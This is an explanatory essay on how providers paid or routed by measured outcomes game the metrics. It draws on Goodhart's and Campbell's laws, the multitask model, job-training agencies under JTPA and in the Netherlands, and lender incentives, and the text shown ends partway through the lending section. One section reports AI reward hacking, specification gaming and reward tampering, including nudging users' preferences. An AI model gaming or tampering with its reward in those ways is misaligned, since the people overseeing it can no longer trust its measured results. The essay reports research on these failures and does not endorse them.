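# Paying and Routing Providers by Measured Outcomes: How the Metrics Get Gamed

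## Paying for measured outcomes: how it works and how it goes wrong

Outcome-based payment is a contract that pays for a recorded result instead of for time, effort or usage. Governments pay training agencies for each trainee who finds a job, and software companies charge for each support request that their AI systems resolve. The payer, whom economists call the principal, sets the measure. The provider, whom they call the agent, does the work and may be an agency, a lender, a seller, a company or an AI system. Some payers also use the recorded results to assign future work. Their software, called a router, gives each job to a provider, usually based on how that provider's earlier jobs turned out. A good record then brings the provider more work, either instead of a bonus or in addition to one.

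The measured outcome is the recorded result that triggers payment or more work, such as a placement, a default or a star rating. It only approximates the true outcome, which is what the payer wants, such as a person in a suitable, lasting job. A provider who improves the measured outcome without improving the true one is gaming the measure.

Payers put up with the gap because they can see results but mostly cannot see effort. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, sets out the classic version of the problem, in which the provider chooses how hard to work and the payer observes only output, which depends on both effort and luck. A flat fee leaves moral hazard, the temptation to lower effort or quality when the payer cannot observe it. Paying by output restores the reason to work but also makes the provider bear the luck. In the simplest case, where the provider keeps a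 share b of output, the best share is b = 1/(1 + rσ²c″). Here r is the provider's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in output, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. The best share is between zero and one, and it shrinks as luck has more effect on output.

In that model, the number that determines payment is exactly what the payer wants, so the only drawback to strong incentives is risk. Gaming starts when the number differs from what the payer wants.

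### The loop

Suppose a school district hires tutoring companies to help pupils learn, and pays each company according to how much its pupils' test scores rise.

1. The district picks a measure. It settles on test scores because it already collects them, and because in past years the pupils who scored well tended to know more.
2. It attaches consequences. Each point of gain earns a fee, or the companies with the largest gains receive next year's pupils.
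3. The companies adapt. They change how they teach, whom they enrol and how they prepare pupils for the test.
4. The records change. A score now reflects all of those adjustments as well as what the pupil knows.
5. The district uses the changed records to set next year's fees and to allocate next year's pupils, and the companies adapt again.

This is a feedback loop, and its weak point is where the scores feed back into the district's decisions. In the fifth step, the district still relies on a relationship it observed before the first step, when nobody's income depended on the scores. Errors can also build up. If drilling on old papers raises scores faster than teaching does, pupils move from the companies that teach to the companies that drill, and each year's records hold less evidence of what teaching would have achieved.

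### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about this loop came from monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Charles Goodhart was then a policy adviser at the Bank of England, where he worked from 1968 to 1985, according to his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997). His paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, given at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975 and reprinted in 1984, describes experience with the new approach as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

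Central banks in those years wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so many adopted a monetary aggregate, a measure of the cash and bank deposits in the economy, as an intermediate target. Each chose the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income in the past. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart's later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway. But he was struck that, in most countries, the worst breakdown was in the aggregate the authorities had chosen to target. This led him to remark in Sydney that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities rely on it to control something.

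Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, based on some limited observation and no deeper theory. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* records that the version most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities. Her version is stronger, since Goodhart described only a tendency. It also omits his point that authorities want to show they have met their targets, and so may hold back from intervening when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the results. Payers are therefore not always victims of gaming, since an official whose programme reports record numbers may not want to question them.

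The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar view in the 1970s from evaluating government social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, says that Campbell reached it before Goodhart and that each worked independently. Campbell's law, quoted in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), states that the more a number is used to make decisions in a society, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

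Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but he gave specific cases. Police departments under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved left citizens' complaints unrecorded until they had solved them. They also helped burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to earlier burglaries, some of which the burglars may not have committed. In Texarkana, contractors whose fee depended on pupils' test gains were found to be teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that higher scores on that test were the agreed goal. Goodhart's remark covers only the loss of a useful statistic in these cases, while Campbell's law also covers the harm to policing and schooling.

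### Four ways for a measure to fail

Goodhart's law describes a result without explaining its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four causes, and the tutoring contract could suffer from all four.

In the *regressional* variant, nobody does anything wrong. A company's average gain is the sum of its teaching skill and its luck, both in the pupils it drew and on the day of the test. When the district picks the company with the highest gain, it selects for both, so it should expect that company to score lower next year. If skill and luck vary equally across companies and are both normally distributed, a company that scored ten points above average is probably only about five points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. It treats the regressional variant as the easiest to counter, because a payer who knows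 how noisy the scores are can discount them. Discounting corrects the forecast but doesn't remove the noise, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard some divergence between an inexact measure and the goal as unavoidable.

How bad the problem gets depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same simple sum, in which the measure equals the goal plus this discrepancy. When the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. When extreme discrepancies are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), a higher score goes with a worse result among the highest scorers. A district could run into this if marking errors occasionally produced enormous measured gains, because the companies at the top of its league table would mostly be the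 ones with the errors.

*Extremal* failure comes from pushing a measure outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Suppose ordinary companies raise scores by up to five points, and interviews with pupils confirm that these gains reflect real learning. Under the bonus, one company then reports a gain of twenty. Perhaps the only way to gain twenty points is to spend a whole term on old exam papers, in which case the link between scores and learning at smaller gains is no guide to what the pupils learned. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes for such failures. The payer's rule may always have been too simple and fitted only the middle of the range, or the system may work differently at the extreme, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the change is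 abrupt.

The *causal* variant starts when the payer intervenes. Because scores and learning have always risen together in the district, it buys every pupil a course in exam technique. Scores rise, learning stays where it was, and the district can now infer less about differences in knowledge from differences in scores. The district wrongly assumed that raising scores would raise learning, but Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the damage can occur without a mistake. Someone who sites windmills using an accurate model of the wind will still change the wind by building them.

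In the *adversarial* variant, the companies have aims of their own. A company may exploit a selection rule it knows about, for example by opening branches only where scores were about to rise anyway. Or the bonus itself may create the aim, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, which they call "supposed", that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Similarly, a tutoring company might tell its pupils to take the opening test carelessly so that their scores start low and it can collect a fee for raising them.

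These failures often occur together, but they have different remedies. Selection alone causes regressional and extremal failures, so a router that picks among providers will produce them even if no provider knows the router exists. Adversarial failure requires providers who know the rule and can profit from it. Keeping the rule secret may slow those providers down, but it won't stop the router from picking providers whose good results were due to luck.

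### What providers do

Paying for measured outcomes can bring real improvement. Gibbons cites the economist Edward Lazear's study of a car windshield company that moved its installers from salaries to piece rates. Output rose because people worked harder and because the new terms attracted workers who do well under them, both of which theory predicts. Payers have good reason to use piece rates for work this narrowly defined and easy to monitor, but Gibbons treats the case as an exception because few jobs are like it.

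A provider who can choose cases can improve its measured results without working harder by cream-skimming, which means taking the cases most likely to count as successes and avoiding the hard ones. Campbell described this in an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed, where the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed the service. Job-training agencies paid for placements face the same temptation. Even if every record is accurate, the payer still spends part of its money on outcomes that would have happened anyway. A tutoring company could cream-skim by enrolling the pupils who did unusually badly on the first test, because many of them had a bad day and will score higher next time whoever teaches them.

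Paying for measured outcomes can also draw effort away from whatever the payer does not measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the American debate over paying teachers by test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking to teach the basic skills on the exam. This can happen without anyone lying or turning a pupil away, and the payer's records do not show the loss. Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), suggests that a similar problem contributed to the BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The company pressed its exploration arm for measurable finds, while a slight delay in repairing a backup system could seem to carry minimal risk.

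Finally, a provider can manipulate the record. At Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept tightening their goals, some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. According to figures Holmstrom cites, the empty accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost far more through damage to its reputation. In Atlanta, investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 competency test and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. Eleven teachers were later convicted of racketeering.

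These responses are not always easy to tell apart. Until 1992 Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised. Gibbons recounts that the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need. The mechanics did carry out the repairs, and the company's records of them could be accurate. At the food company H.J. Heinz, division managers earned a bonus only if earnings rose on the previous year, and they produced steady growth by moving shipments from one period to another and prepaying for services.

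The shape of Heinz's bonus caused as much trouble as the choice of measure. A salesperson with a monthly target has a reason to delay sales until next month once the target is either met or out of reach. Holmstrom notes that a constant rate per sale removes that reason, because the next sale always earns the same amount. A constant rate does not solve the problem of effort that the measure misses or wrongly rewards.

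### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom sought to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even where good output measures exist and workers respond to incentives. They argued that most jobs contain several tasks, so a bonus also affects how workers divide their attention among them. Gibbons presents a version, developed by the economist George Baker, that reduces the argument to a few lines of algebra.

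The tutoring company puts effort a = (a₁, a₂) into two activities. Each unit of effort in activity i adds fᵢ to the true value for the district and gᵢ to the measure. With f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂), true value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measured gain is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. Effort costs the company ½|a|² = ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit costs more than the last. The district pays a fixed fee plus a bonus b for every unit of measured gain. This version assumes the company does not mind risk, so noise averages out and drops from the calculation.

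The company chooses a to maximize b(g·a) − ½|a|², which gives a = b·g. This choice doesn't depend on f, the district's values. The surplus the two parties can share, which is true value minus the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². If f·g is positive, the surplus rises until b = (f·g)/|g|² and then falls, because the first term grows in proportion to b and the second in proportion to b².

Let a₁ be real teaching and a₂ be drilling on old test papers. A unit of either raises scores by 1, so g = (1, 1). A unit of teaching is worth 1 to the district, while a unit of drilling is worth −0.5 because it takes up lesson time, so f = (1, −0.5). This gives f·g = 0.5 and |g|² = 2, so the best bonus is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

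| Bonus rate b | Effort on each activity | Measured gain | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Raising the bonus from 0.25 to 1 quadruples the measured gain and turns a small surplus into a loss of 0.5. Pupils learn more at the higher rate, so a district that checked only for learning would be satisfied. But the cost of effort rises sixteenfold, and half of that cost is for drilling. The district ends up covering all of it, because no company will sign a contract that leaves it worse off. If the district could observe teaching and buy one unit of it directly, the surplus would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, eight times the surplus from even the best bonus.

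Gibbons rewrites the best bonus as (|f|/|g|) cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g. The ratio adjusts for scale. If a little effort moves the measure a lot, each unit of the measure should earn little. The cosine measures alignment. In the tutoring example, the angle is about 72 degrees, which is close to a right angle. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) likewise describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

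Payers who test a measure against old records are usually testing correlation, which is different from alignment. In Gibbons's illustration, a division's accounting earnings and its parent firm's share price may move together for years because the business cycle drives both. If the firm pays the division's managers on earnings, they will still neglect the long-term work that only the share price reflects. A good measure induces valuable actions when pay depends on it, and payers cannot determine whether a measure will do this by looking at records from before the payments began.

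A payer with a poor measure should usually offer a weak incentive rather than none. In the example, the company does nothing without a bonus, while a small bonus buys some teaching cheaply. The exception is when f·g is zero or negative. If a unit of drilling did as much harm as a unit of teaching did good, the two would cancel and the best bonus would be zero. If drilling did more harm than that, the formula would give a negative rate, which in practice means the district should stop paying on scores.

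Gibbons notes that this algebra assumes effort on one activity does not make the other harder. Real tasks often compete for the same hours, which strengthens the case for weak incentives. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's original analysis, the best contract can be a fixed wage even when one task has an excellent measure, because any bonus on that task would pull attention from an essential task that has no measure. A fixed wage works only if the provider will put in some effort without a bonus, as Holmstrom's lecture states.

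A payer who wants more of a task that is hard to measure can therefore either reward it using whatever poor measure exists or cut the bonus on the task that competes with it. *Misaligned Agents* (2026), which models company managers, rejects raising the reward for the poorly measured task because that would bring more gaming, and focuses instead on which managers a firm selects. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. Some firms add human judgement. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric is famous for its piece rates, but according to the case study that Gibbons cites, about half of a worker's pay there was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of the worker's cooperation, innovation and dependability.

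### When the provider is a trained system

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score, or reward, is a measured outcome, like a test gain. Designers use it because what they want is hard to state exactly and the score is easy to compute. Specification gaming occurs when the system satisfies its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a system trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the course.

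In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) blame the specification, not the learning algorithm. They describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. The researchers argue that a more capable algorithm makes a loose specification more dangerous because it can find intricate solutions that a weaker one would miss.

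Careful wording of the objective also has a limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise one while lowering the other. It proves that if a system may choose among all possible behaviours, including every random mixture of them, two reward functions that rank behaviours differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant, rewarding everything alike. The theorem shows that a harmful change is possible but does not estimate how often a system will find it. For a finite set of behaviours, useful unhackable pairs always exist.

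Like the tutoring company, then, a trained system follows g, whatever the designer's f may be. It may even do something similar to the teacher who corrects the answer sheets. A system that acts in the real world could alter the stored reward, or nudge its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, which Krakovna and colleagues call reward tampering. Akhbari (2026) observes in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that in systems that carry out research automatically, the evaluator that grades the results is the component most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises it directly.

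The company knows what the district wanted and decides to go after the bonus, but a trained system need not intend anything or have any notion of the purpose it defeats. Circling the lagoon scored well, so training made circling more common. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which a motive is even less plausible. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to favour length, and a system trained on its scores will produce longer answers that are no better.

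A trained system also lacks some of the restraints on a human provider. Holmstrom allows that a person may feel a moral dislike of manipulation, and the Atlanta teachers risked prison. The advice to weaken the bonus doesn't carry over directly either, because halving every reward doesn't change which behaviour scores highest. Designers have to limit the pressure in some other way, for instance by stopping the training early or by penalising behaviour that strays far from the system's original behaviour. When a company sells an AI service by results, both kinds of provider are involved, with the company paid under its contract and the system trained on a score. If the company builds that score from the outcome it bills for, the system can learn to game the customer's measure without anyone at the company having planned it.

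## Job-training agencies paid for placements

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which Congress passed in 1982, gave extra money to local agencies whose trainees found jobs. It governed federal training for poor and hard-to-employ Americans until 2000, and its incentive system became a model for other government programmes. Researchers can check its measures against a randomised experiment that the Department of Labor ran at 16 of the agencies in the late 1980s.

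### How the awards worked

More than 620 local agencies ran the programme and had wide freedom to choose whom to admit and how to train them. Under the act, they were supposed to raise trainees' earnings and employment and reduce their reliance on welfare. Measuring those gains directly would have cost too much, so the department used simpler measures. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) describes the rules that 16 states used between 1987 and 1989. For adults, the main measures at first were the share of trainees employed on the day the agency formally closed their case (called "termination"), their average wage on that day, and the agency's spending per trainee placed. Later measures were based on trainees' outcomes 13 weeks after termination.

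States rewarded agencies for their average results over a programme year, not for each placement. When the year ended on 30 June, the state compared each agency's averages with targets adjusted for local conditions, and gave a larger budget to agencies that beat their targets. Each state wrote its own award rule. Georgia paid the full award for reaching the target, Illinois increased the award with results until they were 40 percent above the target, and New Jersey ranked its agencies against one another. The average award was 7 percent of an agency's budget, and the largest was almost 60 percent.

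Agencies had to spend most of this money on training. They could legally have used awards to raise salaries by as much as 15 percent, but hardly any seem to have done so. Managers had other reasons to want the awards. A bigger budget let them help more clients, mayors advertised the awards as victories over poverty, and there were few other figures for judging an agency.

Because payment was based on averages, an agency that cared only about its score would have enrolled just its most promising applicant and left the rest of its budget unspent. Mississippi reserved part of its award money for agencies that spent at least 85 percent of their budgets.

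### Levels and gains

The act was meant to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have earned without the programme, but a placement rate only measures how many have a job when they leave. JTPA counted as a success anyone who arrived with a job and left with the same one. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, found that between a quarter and a third of a sample of 6,500 adult trainees already had a job when training began, and that many of them still had that job when it ended.

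Suppose a payer uses a simpler scheme than JTPA's and offers an agency $2,000 for each client it places. Client A has recent experience and would probably find work without help, while Client B probably would not.

| | Client A | Client B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job without help | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a job with help | 85% | 45% |
| Agency's expected fee | $1,700 | $900 |
| Extra jobs from helping | 0.05 | 0.25 |
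| Payer's cost per extra job | $34,000 | $3,600 |

An agency with one free place will take A, although B would gain five times as much. It could take A, do nothing and still expect $1,600.

The fee distorts which clients an agency accepts more than which accepted clients it helps. Once A and B are both enrolled, helping A adds $100 to the agency's expected income and helping B adds $500, in exact proportion to the extra jobs. An agency that must accept everyone therefore has a reason to help B. It has little reason to help a client C, whose chance of getting a job would rise only from 5 to 10 percent. If help costs $300, the agency loses $200 by helping C, so it will keep C enrolled and do nothing, a practice researchers call parking.

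### Closing cases at the right moment

JTPA's designers knew from its predecessor that agencies would exploit the termination date. The earlier programme tested similar measures without tying money to them, and some trainees stayed enrolled for two or three years after their last contact with the agency. Agencies could avoid reporting a failure by keeping a jobless trainee's case open. JTPA therefore required agencies to close a case after 90 days without services.

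Agencies used the 90 days they had to close a case to raise their reported employment rates. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke documented this in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004), and they summarise the evidence in a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards*, edited by Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011). Using records from the 16 agencies in the experiment, they compared the day each trainee's training ended with the day the agency closed the case. On average, agencies closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job when training ended, and otherwise held it open until the trainee found work or the 90 days ran out. The reported employment rate was 58.3 percent, but it would have been 47.0 percent if agencies had reported everyone on the last day of training.

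The yearly targets encouraged a second way of gaming the metric. For example, an agency with a 60 percent target might have closed 100 cases by the last day of the year and have ten more trainees who have finished training but have no job.

- If 70 of the 100 had jobs, the agency can close all ten cases and still score 64 percent. It does so, and starts the new year without them.
- If 62 had jobs, it can afford to close only three, which leaves it at 60.2 percent. It holds the other seven over to July.
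- If 55 had jobs, the year is lost. It closes all ten, so that they do not count against next year's award.

If an agency has closed N cases, Nₑ of them with jobs, and is above its target S, it can close up to Nₑ/S − N waiting jobless cases without falling below the target. The records fit this pattern. Agencies closed jobless cases sooner at year-end when they were far above or far below their targets, and held them when the result was close. A caseworker's wish to keep helping someone would not explain why the decision depended on the agency's running average.

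Courty and Marschke found that these games did harm beyond inflating the figures, which the department could have discounted. Earnings gains were smaller at the agencies that timed their terminations most, which suggests that the timing took staff away from training. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because a badly run agency might both train poorly and play games. But agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, as the year closed, and people who trained in June gained less.

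### Did the measures predict gains?

Even an ungamed placement rate is useful only if agencies with good rates also produce large gains. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in a paper also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, tested this with data from the experiment, in which researchers randomly admitted some accepted applicants and excluded the others for 18 months. Nobody can observe one person's gain, so Heckman and his coauthors sorted adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, schooling, race and welfare receipt. For each subgroup, they estimated the gain in earnings and employment over the control group after 18 and 30 months. They then checked whether the subgroups that scored well on JTPA's short-term measures also gained the most.

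The short-term measures had essentially no correlation with earnings gains, and many of the estimated relationships were negative. In one regression, each extra dollar of hourly wage at termination went with $465 more in earnings gains over 18 months, but the standard error was $395 and wages explained only 3 percent of the variation. The one favourable result was that, among men, subgroups with more people in work at follow-up tended to have larger earnings gains. Estimates for small subgroups are noisy, which makes relationships look weaker, but the findings of five earlier studies of training programmes also ranged from strongly negative to mixed. The most favourable study examined a programme that trained similar people for a single occupation.

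One explanation is that good training leads some people to seek more education. They work less in the following months and earn more later, so an early check counts them as failures.

### How much cream-skimming?

Critics of JTPA worried most that agencies would pick people who would have found work anyway. The studies that Heckman and colleagues review disagree on how often this happened. In Tennessee, one estimate suggests that the placement rate would have fallen from 70.7 to 61.6 percent if eligible people had entered at random. But people also choose whether to apply, and many eligible people with steady low-wage jobs never do. A study that followed people through each stage of entry at four agencies found that the least educated were often unaware of the programme. It also found signs that staff favoured more employable applicants at the last stage, where staff had most influence. Among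 applicants already accepted, those without a high-school education or recent work were less likely to be enrolled.

Caseworkers in Corpus Christi, Texas, instead favoured applicants with low expected earnings, even though this was against their agency's financial interest. They apparently wanted to help the people who were worst off.

Any cream-skimming that took place seems to have reduced efficiency little. Among women, the programme's effect on earnings was zero for the lowest-earning fifth and then roughly constant up to the top tenth. (This assumes that training would not change anyone's rank in the earnings order.) Few personal characteristics reliably predicted who would gain, although the samples were too small to rule out sizeable differences. JTPA's real trainees show no clear difference as large as the fivefold gap in gains between the invented clients A and B. Heckman and colleagues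 conclude that opposition to cream-skimming has to rest on fairness, since choosing the hard cases instead would sacrifice little efficiency.

The companies that did the training also faced incentives. The agency in Cook County, Illinois, paid its contractors by results and chose them mainly on their cost per placement in earlier contracts, much as a routing system would. It set them tougher targets than the state had set for the agency, so that it could still meet its own if some of them fell short.

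### The Dutch contracts

JTPA awards were a modest supplement to a fixed budget. Between 2002 and 2005, the Dutch benefit administration went much further, moving some of its private job-placement contracts to terms that paid nothing unless the client found work. Koning and Heinrich (2013) used its records to study the effects of this change in *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects*.

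The administration sorted unemployed and disabled people into 18 types, such as older workers or people with good job prospects, and assigned them to providers in groups. It fixed the payment terms before providers bid. Some types moved from partly to fully outcome-based pay while others did not, so the researchers could compare how results changed for each, a method called difference-in-differences. They also had records of people who never started a programme, and could separate clients who failed to turn up from those whom providers sent back. To detect parking, they looked at how quickly successful clients found work. If providers concentrate on the easy cases, the clients who find jobs should find them sooner.

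*Cream-skimming, parking and other intended and unintended effects*, a study published by the Dutch policy bureau CPB, found that full outcome pay raised placements among the more employable clients, but their jobs lasted no longer. It did not raise placements among people with poor prospects. Signs of selection and parking appeared mainly in small client groups, where a few failures could cost a provider much of its income. They were minimal in large groups, and overall the gaming had little effect on results. In its headline for the study, CPB said that placement bonuses have hardly any unwanted effects.

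This tempers the American findings because much of the trouble in JTPA came from how the awards were structured. Dutch providers earned the same amount for each additional placement, so they had no yearly target to narrowly meet and little to gain from delaying the recording of a failure until July. They received their clients in groups sorted by difficulty. They could return some clients, but a provider that returned too many risked losing future contracts. The example of clients A and B suggests that a provider that cannot choose its clients has much less scope to profit from the gap between levels and gains.

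In the Dutch study, full outcome pay was used mostly for people who were easy to place. It covered 63 percent of the contracted groups of unemployed people with good prospects and none of those with bad prospects. The study is therefore better evidence of how such contracts work for a client like A than for one like B. If the payer wanted lasting jobs, the extra placements were also only part of its goal.

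### Repairs and their costs

The most direct answer to skimming is to pay agencies more for placing difficult clients, or to set lower targets for agencies that serve them. In the example, a fee of about $3,780 for placing B would make B as attractive as A. JTPA adjusted the targets. In 1987 the adult employment target started at 62.4 percent, a level that about three-quarters of agencies had previously exceeded, and a federal formula then raised or lowered it for each agency. If 35 percent of an agency's clients received welfare, against a national average of about 30, its target fell by 1.4 points. Each extra point of local unemployment lowered the target by another 0.6 points, which also kept agencies from being blamed for a recession.

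But the formula could use only what the department recorded. Courty, Heinrich and Marschke (2011), in *Setting the Standards*, point out that a caseworker also sees an applicant's motivation and personal obstacles, and can use them when deciding whom to help. An agency can therefore collect the allowance for a hard-to-place group while enrolling the people in it who are easiest to place. This may have happened in Tennessee, where trainees on welfare were much less likely to have dropped out of high school than other eligible people on welfare, although self-selection could produce the same pattern. More detailed records would leave agencies less room to do this, but collecting them takes work, which is partly why JTPA's formula left out employment histories.

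Measuring later makes it harder to profit from a well-chosen date, but agencies adapted when JTPA began checking trainees 13 weeks after termination. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered this part of a survey by Courty and Marschke said their staff had started monitoring people through the follow-up period. Some offered childcare, transport or clothing allowances, and some pressed employers to keep the trainee on. One agency telephoned in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Every administrator said contact stopped after the follow-up period. Some of this help may have made jobs last, but much of it seems aimed at the 13th week. Longer periods leave less room for such tactics, but tracking people costs money and managers wait longer to learn how they are doing. That delay is an even worse problem in lending. Courty and Marschke suggest measuring on a random day within a long window, much as tax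 authorities choose whom to audit.

Paying agencies for the gain over a comparison group would address the central problem, but it is the most expensive fix. The JTPA experiment took seven years and cost more than $21 million for 16 agencies. It also required turning away people who wanted help, and its results came far too late to set yearly awards. Comparing trainees' earnings before and after the programme is much cheaper but misleading, because people tend to enter training just after their earnings dip. Many would have recovered anyway, like the pupils who had a bad day on the tutoring company's first test.

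But a payer who sees only placement rates, with no comparison, cannot tell which training is worth buying. In *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues studied training in two states under the law that replaced JTPA, matching workers' records with their employers'. Training moderately raised employment and earnings for disadvantaged adults but not for dislocated workers, who had lost their jobs in layoffs.

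The department relied mostly on revising its measures as it learned how agencies responded to them.

| Measure or rule | How agencies responded | What the government changed |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline for closing a case (before JTPA) | Kept jobless trainees on the books, some for years | Required closure after 90 days without services |
| Job on the day the case closes | Closed successes at once and held the rest | Checked trainees 13 weeks later |
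| Job 13 weeks later | Monitored and supported trainees until that week | Checked after six months, and compared earnings before and after |
| Spending per trainee placed | Appeared to favour short, cheap services | Dropped the measure, then brought cost measures back under the next law |

Courty and Marschke see this as learning by trial and error. They doubt that a payer can avoid it, because records from before the payments began do not show how agencies will game a measure. They found some evidence of the problem in JTPA's follow-up measures, whose correlation with earnings gains appeared to weaken once awards depended on them.

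A payer that revises its measures must keep investigating its agencies, and it may discard a measure that was doing some good. The department dropped the cost measure after critics blamed it for discouraging long courses. Agencies then offered more classroom vocational training, which produced the smallest earnings gains of the main types of training, and average gains fell. Marschke studied these changes, and Heckman and colleagues describe his work in their 2011 book. He found that the later check had pushed agencies towards more useful training, but that dropping the cost measure offset the benefit.

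### After JTPA

In addition to the changes in the table, the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which replaced JTPA in 2000, introduced surveys of trainees and employers. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that local agencies might still be choosing whom to serve mainly to meet targets.

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 moved the checks later again, to the second and fourth quarters after a person leaves the program. It uses a statistical model to adjust states' targets for their clients and economies. It also lets local boards spend up to a tenth of certain funds on pay-for-performance contracts, which must include independent validation of the results. Validation can catch false reports, but it can't show whether a client would have found the job anyway.

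The newest federal scheme, created by a law of July 2025, lets students use Pell Grants from July 2026 for job-training courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. To qualify, a course must place at least 70 percent of its graduates in jobs, and its price must not exceed what the law calls their "value-added earnings". *States Should Consider Earnings Outcomes for Workforce Pell Programs*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, welcomes the earnings benchmark as a way to limit funding to courses that demonstrably raise earnings. It urges states to check courses against the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance.

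With those records, providers can't choose the date, which would have prevented JTPA's timing games. But the law defines "value-added earnings" as graduates' median earnings, adjusted for local prices, minus 150 percent of the poverty line. The amount subtracted doesn't depend on what students earned before they enrolled. A course that recruits people who already earn good wages can therefore pass without raising anyone's pay, while one that raises very low wages to modest ones may fail.

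## Lenders judged by approvals and defaults

A training agency's results take months to appear, and a lender's can take years. Whoever pays the lender learns of an approval within days or weeks, but a borrower can stop paying at any point during the loan. Even researchers rarely follow loans to the end, and usually count a default when a borrower falls 90 days behind within the first year or two. Paying lenders by approvals, or routing applications to them on that basis, therefore rewards volume before the losses appear.

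Judging lenders only by defaults causes the opposite problem. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender for identical loans. Each repaid loan earns the lender $1,000, and each default costs it $5,000. Of the applicants, 500 have long records of repaying debts, and 2 percent of them would default. Another 300 have short records, and 10 percent of them would default. The last 200 have recently missed payments, and 30 percent of them would default.

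| Whom the lender approves | Approval rate | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 10% | $400,000 |
| Long and short records | 80% | 5% | $560,000 |
| Long records only | 50% | 2% | $440,000 |

The lender does best by approving the first two groups. A bonus for approvals would push it to accept everyone, which would cost it $160,000. A lender could reach a default rate of zero by making no loans, and a bonus for a low default rate would push this one to refuse the 300 people with short records, although 270 of them would have repaid. Refusing them would cost the lender $120,000 and is the lending version of the cream-skimming seen in job training.

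### Paying loan officers by volume

In 2005 one of the largest American commercial banks tried tying pay to loan volume for about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division. Until then they had earned fixed salaries for screening applications. The bank now wanted them to find new customers too, as officers at competing banks did. *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied the trial using more than 30,000 applications from 2004 and 2005.

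The bank cut the officers' salaries by 20 percent and added a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on the dollars lent, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly the officer reached decisions, and none of it depended on repayment. Officers lost the bonus if reviewers found more than 5 percent of their approvals unsatisfactory.

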